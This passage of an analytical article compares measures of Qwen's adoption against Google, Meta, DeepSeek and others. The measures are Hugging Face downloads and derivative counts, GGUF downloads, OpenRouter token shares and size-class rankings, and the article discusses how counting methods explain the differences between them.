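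If the Hub total is the right explanation, ModelScope has little to do with the gap, and most of the 955 million are downloads from before 2026. The Next Web would also be wrong to criticize Alibaba's number as larger than what Hugging Face recorded. Hugging Face would have recorded about 3 billion Qwen downloads over more than three years, and its August report would have covered only the most recent seven months.

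Anyone who saved the all-time download counts for every repository in the Qwen account in mid-August could test this by adding them up. A total close to 3 billion would show that Hub downloads alone were enough to reach Alibaba's figure, while 2.5 billion would mean that Alibaba had included something else.

### Twice as many derivatives

Alibaba's count of derivatives, more than 300,000, is also much higher than Hugging Face's 151,448. Both are running totals, so the period can't explain the difference here. Alibaba must have either included more platforms or used a broader definition of a derivative.

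Counting more platforms is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Platforms other than the Hub would need to hold almost 149,000 Qwen derivatives to account for it. ModelScope had just over 70,000 models of every kind in June 2025. Even if all of those had been Qwen derivatives, which they weren't, it would have had to add nearly 80,000 more in the following 14 months.

A broader counting rule can easily produce such a gap. In its spring survey, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag, a label that helps people search the Hub. The broader count was about 1.8 times the narrower one, even though both covered the same platform. Applying that ratio to the August figure gives about 268,000, which closes most of the gap with Alibaba's 300,000.

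Alibaba was evidently using a broad rule to count derivatives on the Hub well before that. It reported more than 180,000 Qwen derivatives "on Hugging Face" at the end of October 2025. Hugging Face's narrower count for the same site was about 113,000 almost five months later.

The narrower rule seems to leave out some models that descend from Qwen. In the passage of the August report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face names Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. When someone trains Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model further, Hugging Face seems to credit the result to Unsloth, even though the model originally came from Alibaba.

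Those models can explain only part of the gap. Unsloth's total must be below Google's 82,506, so even if all its derivatives came from Qwen, adding them would bring Qwen's total to less than 234,000. The rest of the gap would have to come from copies of other people's copies, models whose uploaders didn't name a base model, or loosely tagged models.

Compressed copies show how much a count can miss. A table on Hugging Face from June 2026 divides Qwen's derivatives by type:

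| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 94,320 |
| Finetunes | 28,908 |
| Quantized copies | 9,564 |
| Merges | 0 |
| Other | 1,761 |
| Total | 134,553 |

The zero for merges can't be right, since people do merge Qwen models. All 20 organisations in the table have zero merges, so the method probably either misses them or puts them in another category. The number of quantized copies also looks too small. The AI Wire reported 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in August, about three times as many, and GGUF is only one of the formats used for quantized models. Two months of new uploads can't plausibly explain the difference. Many of the conversions may come from finetunes or other people's copies, and a count of direct derivatives wouldn't link those to Alibaba.

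A count based on tags, by contrast, can include too many models. For example, a developer may train a new model from scratch using Qwen's published design, and its page may carry a Qwen tag even though the model contains none of Alibaba's weights. So 300,000 isn't necessarily more accurate than 151,448.

Alibaba also seems to have presented a Hugging Face count as a worldwide one at least once before, when counting derivative models. It reported more than 170,000 derivatives worldwide in late September 2025, and more than 180,000 on Hugging Face alone a month later. If the September count had included many models on ModelScope, the October count should have been lower, because it left them out. Instead it was about 10,000 higher, roughly what a month of new uploads would add. This precedent makes it easier to believe that Alibaba did the same with the 3 billion downloads.

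## Do other measures of adoption give the same ranking?

Qwen also ranks ahead of Google and Meta in a narrower count of language-model downloads, in the number of derivative models, and in downloads of model files for personal computers. Its lead on these measures is usually much smaller than in the August totals. On hosted services and among the largest models, Qwen often trails its strongest rivals, which are DeepSeek, OpenAI and several newer Chinese developers.

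### A count of about 1,500 language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts Hub downloads for about 1,500 selected models. The list covers prominent models that read and write text and came out after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It leaves out embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and older models such as BERT, so there is no need to decide which old models belong in Google's and Meta's totals.

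Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand download data from November 2023 to 10 July 2025 for six leading developers. Since then, Lambert and Brand's own program has recorded the all-time download count of every public model each day.

The older data contained large, unexplained jumps, so they cleaned it with a filter that compares each day with a model's normal variation. Suppose a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of days. The filter allows 2.5 times that 4,000 spread, or 10,000 downloads. The usual version of this method adds that to the upper figure of 14,000, so any day above 24,000 is an outlier. The filter would catch a sudden burst of 500,000 downloads but miss a test system that fetches the model 5,000 times every day, because that raises the ordinary days too.

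The filter seems to have removed many downloads. Lambert and Brand report a cleaned total of 2.04 billion by March 2026, but also write that the same models had more than 3 billion. In the cleaned count, the whole Qwen family has only 325 million downloads up to September 2025, less than half of what AI World found for the smaller Qwen2.5 models that year.

Data from August 2025 onwards is unfiltered, so later spikes count in full. This may exaggerate recent growth, and most of Qwen's downloads are recent.

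Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, by this count. The date falls close to the change in method, and the gap in August was only 23 million, so a different filter might have moved the crossing by weeks or months. By March 2026 the gap was about 428 million:

| Region | Downloads by March 2025 (millions) | Downloads by March 2026 (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 11.9 times |
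| United States | 177 | 723 | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 2.5 times |

Qwen accounts for more than four fifths of the Chinese total. It passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. By March 2026 it had 942.1 million to Llama's 476.0 million, a twofold lead that is much smaller than the ninefold lead over Meta in the August report.

Much of the difference comes from the periods covered. Between September and March, Qwen gained 617 million downloads and Llama 152 million, about four to one. In February alone, Qwen had 153.6 million, six times Llama's monthly average over the same period. The August report covers mostly later months, and its Qwen total probably includes embedding and speech models that Lambert and Brand leave out.

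Their figures also show that Google had at most 247 million downloads, the total for all American models except Llama. Qwen therefore had at least 3.8 times as many as Google.

The Qwen team said its models had more downloads in December 2025 than those of eight rivals combined. That also holds in this count, with 87.5 million downloads for Qwen and 61.3 million for the eight rivals. Neither comparison includes Google.

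### Who makes new models from Qwen?

Qwen also leads in derivatives, which take more deliberate work than downloads. Its 151,448 derivatives in the August report were 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times Llama's, according to the passage Constellation Research quotes. Google has 82,506, and those ratios imply about 58,000 for Meta, including about 32,000 from Llama.

The order is the same for derivative models as for downloads, but Qwen has only 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google. Google's count probably includes many models that people trained from BERT over the years. Similarly, nearly half of Meta's derivatives come from models other than Llama.

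Lambert and Brand use a stricter count. They include a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its base model is on their list, and they leave out GGUF copies. On this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent, while Gemma's has stayed at about 10 percent. February was exceptional because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but Qwen's share had been at least 40 percent since May 2025.

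It is less clear when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand date it to June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, and Llama led in the second half of 2024. Mid-2025 is a safer date, since Hugging Face wrote that Qwen had the most derivatives by then.

The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing since the August report. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Fall 2026*, published on 30 November, puts it at over 170,000, according to 凤凰网. Four more months at the earlier rate of 180 to 210 a day would bring the total to between 173,000 and 177,000, so the new figure is consistent with steady growth.

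The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face credits Qwen's popularity as a base model to its regular releases, wide range of sizes and Apache 2.0 licence. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 81 percent of Chinese ones have an Apache licence or the similarly permissive MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American ones. Another 30 percent of the American models don't clearly state a licence.

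Derivative counts also have weaknesses. Adapters made up 70 percent of Qwen's derivatives in June, and a person with some training data and one graphics card can make an adapter in an evening. Software can also make and upload models with little human attention. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub. That figure covers datasets and apps as well as models, and Hugging Face hasn't published how many Qwen derivatives came from agents.

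### Files for personal computers

Downloads of GGUF files are a better guide to local use than total downloads. Qwen has about 39.6 million GGUF downloads a month, according to 华尔街见闻's coverage of the August report. That is nearly twice Gemma's figure and over five times Llama's, which implies a little over 20 million for Gemma and less than 8 million for Llama. Hugging Face also ranked Gemma second for local use in its announcement on X.

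These figures must credit downloads to the original model's developer, because Alibaba itself published very few of the GGUF conversions of Qwen. Most of these downloads are therefore probably missing from the August company totals. Adding them would raise Google's monthly average by a third, from 60 million to about 80 million, the largest proportional increase of the three. Qwen's average would rise by 14 percent, from 292 million to about 332 million, so it would fall from 4.9 times Google's to just over 4 times.

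GGUF downloads don't measure the number of users either, since someone who tries five versions of a model to see which fits in memory adds five downloads.

The table compares Qwen's lead on each measure so far. Where a source covers only Gemma or Llama, the table gives the name.

| Measure | Qwen compared with Google | Qwen compared with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's August totals, 2026 | 4.9 times | 9.0 times |
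| Lambert and Brand, all-time to March 2026 | at least 3.8 times | 2.0 times (Llama) |
| Derivatives, August 2026 | 1.8 times | 2.6 times, or 4.7 times (Llama) |
| GGUF downloads per month | nearly 2 times (Gemma) | over 5 times (Llama) |

Qwen comes first in every row, but its lead over Google is less than half as large for derivatives and GGUF files as in the August download totals. Those two measures depend most on people choosing a particular model.

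### What do people use on OpenRouter?

Download counts don't measure how much people use a model afterwards. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models on many companies' servers. It measures its own customers' use of a model by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

Lambert and Brand obtained OpenRouter's token counts for the ten most used open models of each month. Chinese models processed 72.7 percent of these tokens in January 2026, up from 2.8 percent in November 2024. DeepSeek had 31.1 percent and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent. All other Chinese developers together had 14.4 percent, so Qwen's share was less than half of DeepSeek's. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August of that year.

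The ranking may understate Qwen's share considerably because it includes only the ten most used models. Alibaba released 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone, while use of DeepSeek is concentrated in a few models. If the tenth most used model had 3 percent of tokens, a developer with twelve models at 2 percent each would handle almost a quarter of the traffic but wouldn't appear in the data.

Later figures don't put Qwen near the top either. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙, reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese. It names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, but not Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, came seventh. Open Source For You reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 3 to 9 August, but gives no separate figure for Qwen.

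Hugging Face's November report also cites OpenRouter data on DeepSeek and GLM. According to 凤凰网, the newest models of the two families account for about a fifth of requests, apparently counting only those connected with AI agents.

However, OpenRouter's customers are an unusual sample. They are developers who want to switch easily between models, which they can do by changing a name in their program. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent of the tokens a month later. A company that has built its product around a model on its own servers can't switch nearly as fast.

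The sample also excludes most of the places where people would use Qwen. It doesn't count businesses that pay Alibaba Cloud directly for Qwen or people who run Qwen3-0.6B on a laptop. Small models suit local use, and few developers need a marketplace to run one.

Token counts also weight some kinds of work much more heavily than others. A coding agent may reread thousands of lines of a program before every change, so one programmer can use more tokens in a day than hundreds of people asking short questions. Models good at this work, such as GLM-5.2, rank high by tokens even if they have relatively few users.

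### Where Qwen trails

In Interconnects, Lambert describes adoption of large models as Qwen's weakness. Four DeepSeek models, two versions each of V3 and R1, have far more downloads than Qwen's large models. Lambert and Brand later put DeepSeek's share of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters at 47 percent. Qwen has 44 percent of downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and models of that size account for about three quarters of all the downloads they track.

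Their lists of the most downloaded models, from 23 May 2026, show where Qwen's lead ends:

| Size (billions of parameters) | Most downloaded model (millions) | Most downloaded Qwen model (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B (108.0) | the same |
| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8) | the same |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8) |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b (68.3) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6) |
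| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6) | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3) |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b (37.8) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4) |
| over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8) |

A Qwen model comes first only in the two smallest size classes. Qwen does better when the downloads of all its models in a class's top ten are added together, because it usually has several. It then leads clearly from 10 to 50 billion parameters and narrowly from 7 to 9 billion, with 292 million downloads to Llama's 268 million.

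In Lambert and Brand's lists, Qwen trails above 50 billion parameters, although they describe the very largest models as the only class where it lacks a significant lead. In the 50–100 billion class, Llama has 48 million downloads and Qwen has 28 million. In the next class up, OpenAI's one model has more than twice as many downloads as Qwen's four.

All-time counts favour older models, so Lambert and Brand also compare models at the same age and of similar size. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric:

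RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

*D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has received *t* days after its release. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among models in the same size class, *b*. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days, when the tenth-highest count for its class was about 1.5 million, so its score was 4.09.

Alibaba's newer large models do well on this measure, though some rivals do better. Thirty days after release, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 10.10 and Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 20.21. After 90 days, Qwen's model scored 5.85, GLM-5 7.43 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 9.55. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored 20.31 after 180 days.

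Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* continues this work with scores for individual models. In September 2026 it covered 817 models from 270 organisations. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released that month, scored 3.39 after seven days, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had scored 4.22 at the same age. The two scores may use different reference groups, since Lambert and Brand update the groups every quarter, but Qwen is evidently competitive at this size.

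### Companies that build on open models

Most public evidence of company use is about open models in general. In a March survey, Hugging Face reported that more than 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts on the Hub. The survey also cites Airbnb, which has become more involved with open models, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company whose training service, Tinker, offers only open-weight models. It doesn't specify which models the two companies use.

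Interconnects gives the more specific example of Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, which trained its own model, Composer, from a large Chinese one. Lambert doesn't name the Chinese model, and he uses the example to show why large models matter to American start-ups, so it supports his point about DeepSeek and its peers better than it supports Qwen's lead.

DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1. The model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. All 24.7 million count for DeepSeek when downloads are grouped by uploader.

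Cost is one reason companies consider Chinese models. 龙 reports an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60 percent of companies have limited their AI spending in some way. One method is routing, in which software sends simple tasks to cheap models and only the hard ones to expensive models. In one software-engineering test in the November report, GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41.

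Nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, went to open models in June 2026. This is further evidence that businesses use open models in working products, but the published figure doesn't separate Qwen from other open models.

### Developers' choices or automated traffic?

Fortune treats adoption of open models as a measure of which technologies developers are building on. Lambert and Brand go further and claim that all available usage data correlates strongly with Hub downloads and follows a similar distribution.

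Measures of adoption agree well about countries but less well about individual companies. Downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter's tokens all shifted from American to Chinese models. But DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026, when it had 128 million all-time downloads, and Qwen had 942 million two months later. Lambert and Brand also note that Xiaomi's rise on OpenRouter was not matched by a rise in downloads.

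The opposing view is that the download totals mostly reflect small models and software that repeatedly downloads them. Lambert has some sympathy with this view, and in Interconnects calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but still the best one available. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

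Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because automated tests load it often. Hugging Face used Lambert and Brand's data to compare the ten most downloaded models in each size class and found a much smaller gap. The median for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters was about four times the median for those above 100 billion.

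The two estimates are compatible if a few small models have very large download totals. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, had 206.8 million downloads by May, more than all the listed Qwen models above 10 billion parameters combined. A single widely used program that loads this model automatically could account for much of that total, though nobody has published evidence that this is happening.

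Qwen also leads in derivatives and GGUF downloads, where test systems should matter much less, so automated fetching alone can't explain why Qwen ranks first. Automated fetching could explain why Qwen's lead over Google is so much larger in ordinary downloads.

Small models have an advantage on those other measures too. A student can train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model further on a single graphics card and run the result on a laptop, but can't do either with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. So derivatives and GGUF downloads are good evidence that Qwen is the leading choice for people who modify models or run them on modest hardware. OpenRouter's figures are more relevant for developers who pay to use the most capable open models on someone else's servers, and DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu do well in those figures.
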